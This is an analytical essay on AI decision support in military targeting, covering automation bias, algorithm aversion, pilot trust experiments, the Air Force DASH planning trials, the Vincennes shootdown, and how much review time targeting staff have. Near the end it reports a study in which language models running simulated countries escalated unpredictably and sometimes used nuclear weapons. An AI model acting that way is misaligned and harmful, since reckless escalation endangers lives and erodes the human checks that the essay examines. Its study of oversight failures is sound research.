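Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims can be true if the seconds refer to single tasks, such as searching images or matching a weapon to a target, and the hours refer to getting a whole command to agree on a plan.

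The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is the best evidence that Maven saves labour, because Probasco's team interviewed the people involved and watched them prepare for an exercise. But the soldiers were firing at practice targets, so the exercise tested how fast a small cell can work and did not measure how often it would pick the wrong building.

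## Why do people accept wrong advice from machines, and reject right advice?

Software saves a targeting staff work only if they accept most of its output. Some of that output will be wrong, so they also need to know when to reject it. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice even though following it would give better results.

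### Wrong flags and missing flags

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission when she acts on bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a drilling rig because software has labelled it a missile launcher. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the machine did not flag it. If the software draws 40 boxes on a satellite image but none around a launcher under some trees, an analyst working through the boxes may never look at the trees. The no-strike search for the drilling company's compound, which returned no results, misled people in the same way.

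Errors of omission are harder to study. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) acknowledge in *What is Human in Judgment?* that their experiment could not detect such errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Wartime records have a similar gap, since investigators can examine a strike on the wrong building but have no record of a launcher that nobody noticed.

### Why people stop checking

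Complacency, the decline in checking that follows a long run of correct output, is easy to understand. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to check a recommendation properly, so that checking 1,000 takes her about 83 hours. If 50 of them are wrong, she spends at least 100 minutes for each error she finds. If better software reduces the errors to 5, that minimum rises to nearly 17 hours. She can work for days without finding anything, while colleagues who approve everything finish sooner and seem to do just as well.

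A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The results of Rovira's battlefield simulation were consistent with this finding.

People who only monitor also lose track of the situation. If software plans a pilot's route, she may not know that it bends to avoid a missile battery, as she would if she had planned it herself. If the software then fails, she has to work out the reason while flying. In the simulator study of four drones, most of the delay came from people not noticing that a drone needed attention.

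Skill fades more slowly. Someone who spends a year approving a computer's identifications gets little practice at making her own, so she becomes worse at recognising a bad one. Engineers call these losses "out-of-the-loop" effects, a confusing name because they can affect a person who is formally in the loop and must approve every shot.

Time pressure makes people more inclined to rely on the machine. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk missile strikes, participants used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time, although their general approach to the problem did not change significantly.

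### Trust measured in the cockpit

The Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which DARPA began in 2019, develops software that flies a fighter in a dogfight while its human pilot manages the wider battle. In December 2022 the software flew a modified F-16, with a safety pilot aboard to take over if necessary. A pilot managing the battle has to decide how often to check the software's flying. She may miss a dangerous manoeuvre if she checks too rarely, but checking constantly would have little advantage over flying the aircraft herself.

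To measure that choice, the programme used two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with nine pilots and nine live dogfight scenarios. Each pilot did a mission-management task while an autonomous agent controlled the aircraft. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and workload, and noted when they switched the autonomy off. They found that switching the autonomy off, checking on it and workload could all serve as signs of trust, and compared these signs with the pilots' own ratings.

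These flights were far more realistic than a survey, because the pilots were professionals in a moving jet and a bad manoeuvre could have hurt them. But there were only nine pilots, and nobody was shooting. The measurements show how much the pilots trusted the software, but Highland and colleagues leave it to later work to judge whether that trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

Sorting it requires knowing how good the software and the pilot are. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation on displays for dogfighting pilots, uses a definition with three probabilities:

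- P(auto) is the chance that the software succeeds at the task.
- P(pilot) is the chance that the pilot succeeds by hand.
- P(trust) is the pilot's own estimate of P(auto).

overtrust: P(trust) > P(pilot) > P(auto)

undertrust: P(trust) < P(pilot) < P(auto)

Suppose a pilot would win 70 per cent of dogfights flying by hand and the software would win 60 per cent. If she thinks the software would win 80 per cent, she hands over a fight she had a better chance of winning herself. If the software would win 90 per cent but she thinks it would win only 50, she keeps a fight she should hand over.

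The definition works for deciding who should fly but is less useful for supervision. A pilot who believes that software is 99 per cent reliable when it is 90 per cent reliable is still right to let it fly, so she does not count as overtrusting it, but she will probably check it less than she should. P(auto) also changes with the situation. Taylor reports that it was difficult to estimate even the software's chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, and that pilots would need a reliable estimate.

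In a later experiment, which ACE partly funded, pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, found that a system for guiding the pilots' attention improved their performance on these tasks, lowered their workload and raised their trust. Higher trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. The flights could not show whether real dogfighting software would be that reliable, because the autonomous control was simulated.

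*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), a study by two employees of the simulator company CAE, comes closer to the job of commanding wingmen. In it, 14 military pilots and 14 novices directed four Collaborative Combat Aircraft from an F-16 simulator. The software scored each suspected air-defence site on how likely it was to be a real target and not a decoy. In some missions the scores were misleading, and participants could catch this by opening the data from each drone's sensors. Participants also rated their trust on a tablet throughout, and Scielzo and Lin found that these ratings helped show how people were using the system.

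The rules in the simulator required participants to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack, so a pilot who followed a misleading score may not have been biased. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that if an armed force's standard procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation has made the mistake.

### When the machine disagrees

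People defer to a machine most easily when they doubt themselves. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues deliberately created that doubt in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could then change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children, to encourage them to take the task seriously.

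The participants did not know that the robot's opinion was random.

| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure is worse than a coin toss would give. People's first answers were usually right, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually wrong. Anyone in the online group who always followed its advice would have been right only about 35 per cent of the time when it disagreed.

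Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, even though it had told everyone that it could make mistakes and nobody had been given evidence that it was good at the task. A humanlike body and voice made little difference. People still reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box. Laboratory participants who changed their minds had initially been about 49 per cent confident, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not.

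Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting. An intelligence analyst can usually replay the video or ask for another sensor, but these participants could not look again. The experiment is therefore a useful warning about decisions made in a few seconds from one still image, but it shows little about what an officer would do with ten minutes and live video.

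In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested many more people on a more realistic task. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

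People changed their first answer in 23 per cent of rounds. This figure is not comparable with Holbrook's, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. But self-doubt had a similar effect. With AI advice, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and about one point less often for each practice round they had got right.

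Changing an answer was not always a mistake. During practice, with no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. People who are nearly guessing lose little by deferring to almost anyone. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who would identify aircraft, but a trained crew should do much better than these participants and so would have more to lose by deferring.

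Mary Cummings, who co-wrote the four-drone study, tested a simplified mock-up of software to help US Navy controllers with a harder decision. When a new target appears, they have to choose which Tomahawk missile already in flight to redirect. She found a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. She considered recognising where the Navy should not automate to be an equally important result. Controllers would really face this decision, although a mock-up leaves out most of the pressure of war.

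### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion can be deadly too. In Kahn and colleagues' account of the USS Vincennes shootdown, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

People often reject right advice from a machine because they have seen it fail. According to research that Horowitz and Kahn cite, people distrust a system more after a failure, even if it is normally very reliable. Confidence in their own ability can also lead people to dismiss good advice. Unfamiliarity with AI may matter too. In the nine-country survey, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice less often than people with somewhat more.

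In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. These rates are low partly because the advice was often right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and views of AI.

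Both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they used only rounds in which the software contradicted the participant, but they seem to have removed few, if any, of the others. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580. The total in the paper is 1,592. If the rounds in which the software agreed are still in the count, a participant who was right, saw the software agree and kept her answer was recorded as rejecting good advice.

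The result for wrong advice does not have this problem, because it includes only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of aversion cannot separate distrust of the software from ordinary confidence in a first answer.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones lets 10 through, and a hurried reviewer who catches 30 per cent lets 35 through. Suppose also that the careful reviewer mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the right recommendations and the hurried one rejects 2 per cent. The table compares both with a reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random.

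| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations stopped | Wrong recommendations approved | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | **10** | 95 |
| Hurried | 15 | **35** | 19 |
| Rejects half at random | 25 | **25** | 475 |

The random reviewer stops more errors than the hurried one, but also rejects half the correct recommendations. A catch rate means little without the number of correct recommendations the reviewer rejected. Rejecting a correct recommendation to strike a launcher can be dangerous, because the launcher survives and may fire.

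The careful reviewer rejects 135 recommendations, 95 of which are right. A commander who looks only at her rejections will see that most were mistakes, and may press her to approve more.

More accurate software can lead to more uncaught errors if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose developers cut the number of wrong recommendations from 50 to 20, and the careful reviewer, who now rarely sees one, relaxes until she catches only 30 per cent of them. She then misses 14, up from 10 before.

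An obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer:

errors approved = wrong recommendations × share the first reviewer misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the first reviewer catches 80 per cent of 50 errors and the second catches 80 per cent of those the first missed, 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 errors get through. To do that, the second reviewer needs different evidence from the first, or at least different weaknesses. Suppose all 10 errors that passed the first review involved buildings that an old database wrongly listed as military. If the second reviewer consults the same database, she sees the same entries and approves all 10. If 5 came from the database and 5 from the first reviewer's tiredness, she might catch 4 of those caused by tiredness, which leaves 6 errors.

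The formula overstates the benefit of a second reviewer if it uses her average catch rate, because the first reviewer has already removed most of the obvious errors and the rest are harder than average. She may also look less closely if she knows a colleague has approved the target, much as the Patriot batteries grew more confident from each other's reports. A second check helps most when the reviewer does not know the first verdict and uses a source the software did not use, such as recent pictures of the building.

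None of this catches errors of omission. If the software fails to detect a school next to a target, the school will not be among the 1,000 recommendations that someone could reject.

### Expertise and training

Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answers after AI advice. That chance rose to a peak of 25 per cent among people with more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

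The curve is suggestive, but it measures how often people changed their answers, not how often changing them was a mistake. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed wrong advice less often, which fits the curve. But in the model that compared the two groups, being at West Point significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, while background in AI, trust in AI and skill at the practice rounds did not.

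Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training is the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which is some evidence for this explanation. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The comparison group from the public hardly distinguished between the two.

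Other explanations are possible. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to far more people. The cadets were volunteers, about 45 per cent of those the researchers invited, and may have been more careful than their classmates. They also made only 20 of the errors in question, so a few different answers would noticeably change their rate. The cadets identified aircraft in a 12-minute online survey, and an officer at the end of a night shift may perform differently.

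*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports a more realistic experiment, in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four uncrewed wingmen in a cockpit simulator and chose one for a strike. In four of the six scenarios, one wingman made errors. The pilots rightly distrusted that wingman and continued to trust the others. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that one faulty machine would reduce people's trust in all of them, which would be a form of algorithm aversion.

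That is encouraging for a force that wants pilots to command several wingmen, but an experiment with 13 people could easily miss a modest loss of trust. The faulty wingman also increased the pilots' workload, so their good judgement took attention they might need elsewhere. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who led the study, said that other researchers need to replicate it.

Expertise only partly protects people from automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that a system's interface can contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. Training can also make the bias worse, as it did when the US Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system.

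### Explanations and accountability

Evidence is mixed on whether people catch more errors when software explains its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs prompt people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

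An accurate explanation can still mislead. With the drilling rig, the software's explanation might be that the vehicle had a long, tube-like shape on it and was in a listed missile depot. Those two details would give the officer reasons to believe the label but wouldn't help her recognize the rig. The date of the database entry would help her much more, because it would prompt her to ask for newer information.

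Making people responsible for a decision does not reliably make them resist a machine's advice either. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision-support systems are particularly prone to ethical problems over accountability. In Holbrook's experiments, the robot stressed that the final decision was the participant's, and most people still reversed their judgement when it disagreed. This is a weak test, though, because nobody had to defend the decision afterwards. An officer who expects a superior to question her about the evidence has a stronger reason to check it.

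Whether an officer accepts a machine's advice depends in large part on which decisions she has to defend. If her headquarters requires written reasons only when she rejects a recommendation, approving is less work and carries less personal risk. She may then approve a target she doubts, even though she has full authority to refuse it. If headquarters asks for reasons only after a mistaken strike, she has a motive to reject anything uncertain, including targets the software has identified correctly.

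## What is gained and lost when machines speed up decisions?

Software can now do in seconds some staff work that used to take 15 minutes. Commanders have good military reasons to want faster decisions, but an officer who may have to defend an approval needs time to check what she is approving.

### The military case for speed

A rocket launcher drives away soon after firing, so a strike that takes an hour to approve may hit an empty road. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes command as a cycle of gathering intelligence, deciding and sending orders. The side that completes the cycle faster can "effectively lap" the other. An essay from Air University, which educates US Air Force officers, describes software that could find and attack targets before the enemy could field a countermeasure. That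 advantage would shrink once the enemy had similar software.

Admiral Cooper said AI had helped American forces in the Iran war cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude together were "reducing Iran's ability to counterstrike".

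The most persuasive example is defensive. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). He said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 480 km/h covers 200 km in 25 minutes, which could take it into range of a missile battery that analysts on the ground already know about.

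Nobody can count the aircraft that Iran would otherwise have shot down, and Conley was praising his own command's work. But speeding up warnings is worthwhile even if some are wrong, because a false warning usually just makes the crew take a detour, whereas striking a false target can kill people.

### How the DASH experiments worked

The US Air Force has tested faster planning in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Programmers watch them work in a simulated battle, write software to help them, and measure what changes. Each experiment lasts about two weeks and takes place in unclassified offices in Las Vegas.

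In the first, in April 2025, the software had to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. American and Canadian crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming*, an official release (Henley, 2025), reports that their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions.

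Every crew did the unaided run first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The Air Force could have checked this by having half the crews use the software first.

In DASH 2, an Air Force experiment in July 2025, software had to rank the best available weapons for destroying an already identified target and give the list to the battle manager. The choices included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber attacks as well as aircraft. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and 30 times as many options as people alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

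Published accounts of DASH 2 give very different figures for the gain in speed. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, as saying the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, said software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By his figures, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund's lower figure may include the time people took to read the output, but he did not say so.

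Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew reading all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, people would read only the top of the list and rely on the software's ranking for the rest.

In DASH 3 in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain built more complete plans, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. They worked on familiar problems, such as planning an airstrike, and unfamiliar ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

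| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match a weapon to an identified target | Build a course of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Time for people alone | Not published | About 10 or 16 minutes, in different accounts | About 19 minutes |
| Time with software | A seventh of the unaided time | Under 10 seconds for a recommendation | Under a minute for a plan |
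| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Errors on par with people's | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

### Why people did so badly in DASH 3

The 48 per cent figure can't be generalised to all military plans. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken people "outside of their comfort zone". Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked under pressure from about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material, some of which they forgot or misremembered.

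To prepare the same material for its software, the company behind the best tool standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a usable form, as Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The published time of less than a minute does not appear to include this work.

The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general. Seven teams competed, so the winner's score partly reflects luck. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Henley does not report the other tools' scores, the number of crews or plans, who judged the plans, or what rules they used.

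The result is still impressive. People at war face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read, and software that stores every missile's range would help with both. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had been sceptical, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

### The infrared weapon and the clouds

The errors in DASH 2 were subtle. One kind was matching an infrared weapon to a target in cloudy weather, when its sensor would have difficulty detecting the target, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A reviewer would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to spot the mistake. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time for "all the checks and balances", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

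Some of these errors are easy to fix. Changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of one company's recommendations that were valid from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. DASH 3 did not show whether developers had solved the weather problem, because its simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers instead announced airfield closures and delays manually.

General Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". But the DASH 3 results suggest that this person may not be able to do it well. Crews whose own plans failed about half the time would have to find the 3 per cent of the software's plans that were wrong, and an airman who cannot write a good electronic warfare plan will probably struggle to spot a bad one.

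Cropsey, then a major general, proposed limiting AI to narrow tasks in which people have "a fairly good intuition" about what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This would make the AI's answers easier to check but would lose some of the benefit, because software helped most in DASH 3 with problems people found unfamiliar.

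A staff could also test a plan in a simulation before using it. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) reports that current command systems lack built-in simulations for comparing plans during live operations, and describes a US Army project to provide one. A simulation would have to include the weather to catch the infrared mistake.

### What a two-week trial cannot show

The DASH trials provide little evidence about whether faster planning leads to more wrongful strikes. In DASH 2 the target was already identified, so if a drilling rig had been mistaken for a missile launcher, a plan to destroy it would have counted as valid as long as the weapon suited a launcher. To learn how well people supervise the software, the Air Force would have to plant wrong targets and bad plans, then publish how many the crews caught.

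A scripted scenario also contains only the surprises its writers thought of, and nobody is trying to deceive the software with decoys or false data. None of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, each was right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody corrected the errors, 0.97¹³, or about 67 per cent, of plans would be free of errors. Later steps might catch some earlier errors, so the calculation shows how errors can accumulate across steps but doesn't predict how many plans would be wrong.

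In May 2026, the Air Force began linking tools in an experiment called MASH. Three programs from different companies identified things on the battlefield, matched forces to them and produced plans. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the software. His estimate includes the human part of the work, so it is a better guide than the 400-fold figure to what a headquarters would gain. Ohlund was still analysing the data when he spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

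The rules of engagement changed partway through a further DASH experiment in July 2026. In the release *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports Ohlund as saying that the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to war, but the release gives no performance figures. Outsiders know even less about similar projects elsewhere, and Park, Shim and Kim (2026) acknowledge in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes their maturity hard to judge.

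### Trading accuracy for time

Suppose an officer gets a fresh look at an approaching aircraft every 20 seconds, and each look gives her a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether it is hostile. If she decides after one look, she is right 70 per cent of the time. Going with the majority of three looks raises that to 78 per cent, and of five looks to 84 per cent. Further looks improve her accuracy less and less, but an aircraft flying at 700 km/h gets almost 4 km closer between looks, so at some point waiting becomes more dangerous than making a wrong decision.

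Good software can give her the same accuracy sooner or more accuracy in the same time. But the calculation holds only if each look is independent. If she has already decided that the aircraft is a fighter and reads every new signal as confirmation, five looks are little more accurate than one.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes was fighting small Iranian boats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots made the ship lean sharply.

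The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs those minutes from the ship's recordings and the crew's testimony. A sailor responsible for identifying aircraft saw a military identification (IFF) code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The code may well have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because his equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. The ship's recordings contain only the code that the airliner was sending, which was a different one.

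Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but it climbed throughout, from 2,500 feet early in the flight to nearly 13,000 when the ship fired its first missile. Operators' consoles showed the correct altitude, but the large screens in front of the captain could not display it. The officer advising him on air threats passed on the false reports without checking the console in front of him.

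Navy medical specialists suggested an explanation they called "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced that an F-14 is attacking may unconsciously reject or distort data that don't fit. One officer did stand up and call out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system identified the airliner as civilian, which is more than the investigation concluded. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system, called Aegis, was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied correct data, which people had to interpret.

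The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He had first planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until about 10 because his crew had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. At the airliner's speed, that gave him roughly another minute and a half. The false reports of a descent reached him during that time, so the delay added to the wrong information he had.

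Two senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the mistake over altitude mattered. Crowe thought it probably did not determine the decision, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

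Events aboard USS Sides, another American warship in the area, partly support Crist. Its captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, and he also considered that F-14s had little ability to attack ships.

### What the Navy learned about stress

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which put experienced officers through realistic simulations with ambiguous contacts, heavy workloads and little time. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) wrote in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers were "not well served" by their equipment.

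Most of the errors the researchers recorded were omissions. Officers failed to take defensive measures, missed steps that the rules of engagement required, or neglected an important contact. After the Vincennes incident, telling everyone to slow down would therefore have been a poor remedy, because it might have prevented some wrongful shots but led officers to miss more threats.

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, links many of these failures to overloaded memory. An officer under stress has trouble remembering an aircraft's altitude from a minute ago and comparing it with the current one. The paper also cites a study in which trained naval personnel showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

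One prototype decision aid graphed each aircraft's altitude and speed, which made a climb easy to see. It listed the evidence that a contact was a threat beside the evidence that it was not. It also showed the earliest and latest moments at which each response would work, so an officer could see how long she could wait. In tests, experienced officers performed significantly better with it.

The TADMUS prototype saved time by sparing officers the work of searching and remembering, while leaving them to form a judgement. Much of the time saved with the DASH tools came from having software propose the answer.

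### How long a reviewer has

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The average time available to review each one is:

time per target = number of teams × hours in the period ÷ number of targets

One person reviewing all 1,000 over 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, only a little longer than the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each, but that would take 60 teams on eight-hour shifts. With 20 teams in total, the average would fall to just under 10 minutes.

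These figures count only the targets that US forces struck. If reviewers rejected one proposal in five, they would have had to review 1,250 proposals to approve 1,000, and a single reviewer's time for each would fall to 69 seconds. Adding teams doesn't allow more time for a step that one person must take. If a single commander approved every strike, that commander would still have 86 seconds for each.

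The calculation changes considerably if staff prepared most of the targets before the war, say 800 of the 1,000, and only 200 were new.

| Arrangement | Average time |
|---|---|
| One reviewer for all 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 20 teams in total, on eight-hour shifts | 10 minutes |
| 20 teams at work at all times | 29 minutes |
| The same, with no review of the 800 old targets | 144 minutes for each new target |
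| The same, with 10 minutes to recheck each old target | 104 minutes for each new target |

The figure of 800 is invented, because the published counts do not separate prepared targets from new ones. But a large share of the first day's targets probably came from existing files. Georgia Tech stresses that the pace that day depended on decades of investment and skilled staff. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says people made the decisive choices for the 2025 American strike on Iran's Fordow nuclear site years in advance, when they designed the weapon and the mission. That slow preparation let the crews act quickly.

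But old files go out of date when an army sells a depot to a drilling company or when a building that belonged to a base becomes a school, as in Minab. The ten-minute recheck in the table leaves about 40 minutes less to review each new target, but it is the only part of the process that could catch such a change.

The pressure also varies during a war. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, 20 teams working around the clock would have about 84 minutes for each target. But as a campaign uses up its prepared targets, a larger share will be new, and those take longer to review.

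### When both sides speed up

A military staff that decides faster than its enemy gains an advantage, but the enemy can buy similar software. If it does, neither side keeps an advantage from speed, and each has less time to decide because the other might act sooner.

Suppose two hostile navies watch each other across a strait, and one detects what looks like a missile launch. If both usually take an hour to respond, an officer can look again, ask another ship or telephone the other side. If each expects the other to strike within two minutes, the officer may feel she has to fire first. If she fires in response to a false alarm, the other navy's software will correctly report an attack.

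Wong and colleagues (2020), at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a wargame set in a future crisis in Asia for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Several countries had AI and autonomous weapons, and the players could choose how much freedom to give them. Some used that choice to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was one exploratory game, so it shows how such escalation could happen but gives almost no evidence of how likely it is.

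In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let five language models control eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are far behind today's. The game was also played in turns, without time pressure, so the experiment is evidence about the advice a machine might give more than about speed. Still, a hurried staff has less chance to notice if that advice is reckless.

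Speed can also calm a crisis. If software identifies a suspected missile as a weather balloon in two minutes instead of 30, the commander has 28 more minutes to think. Responding faster would take that time away, but an armed force could speed up only its warnings if it was confident that it could survive an attack and strike back later.

### Has the saved time gone into checking?

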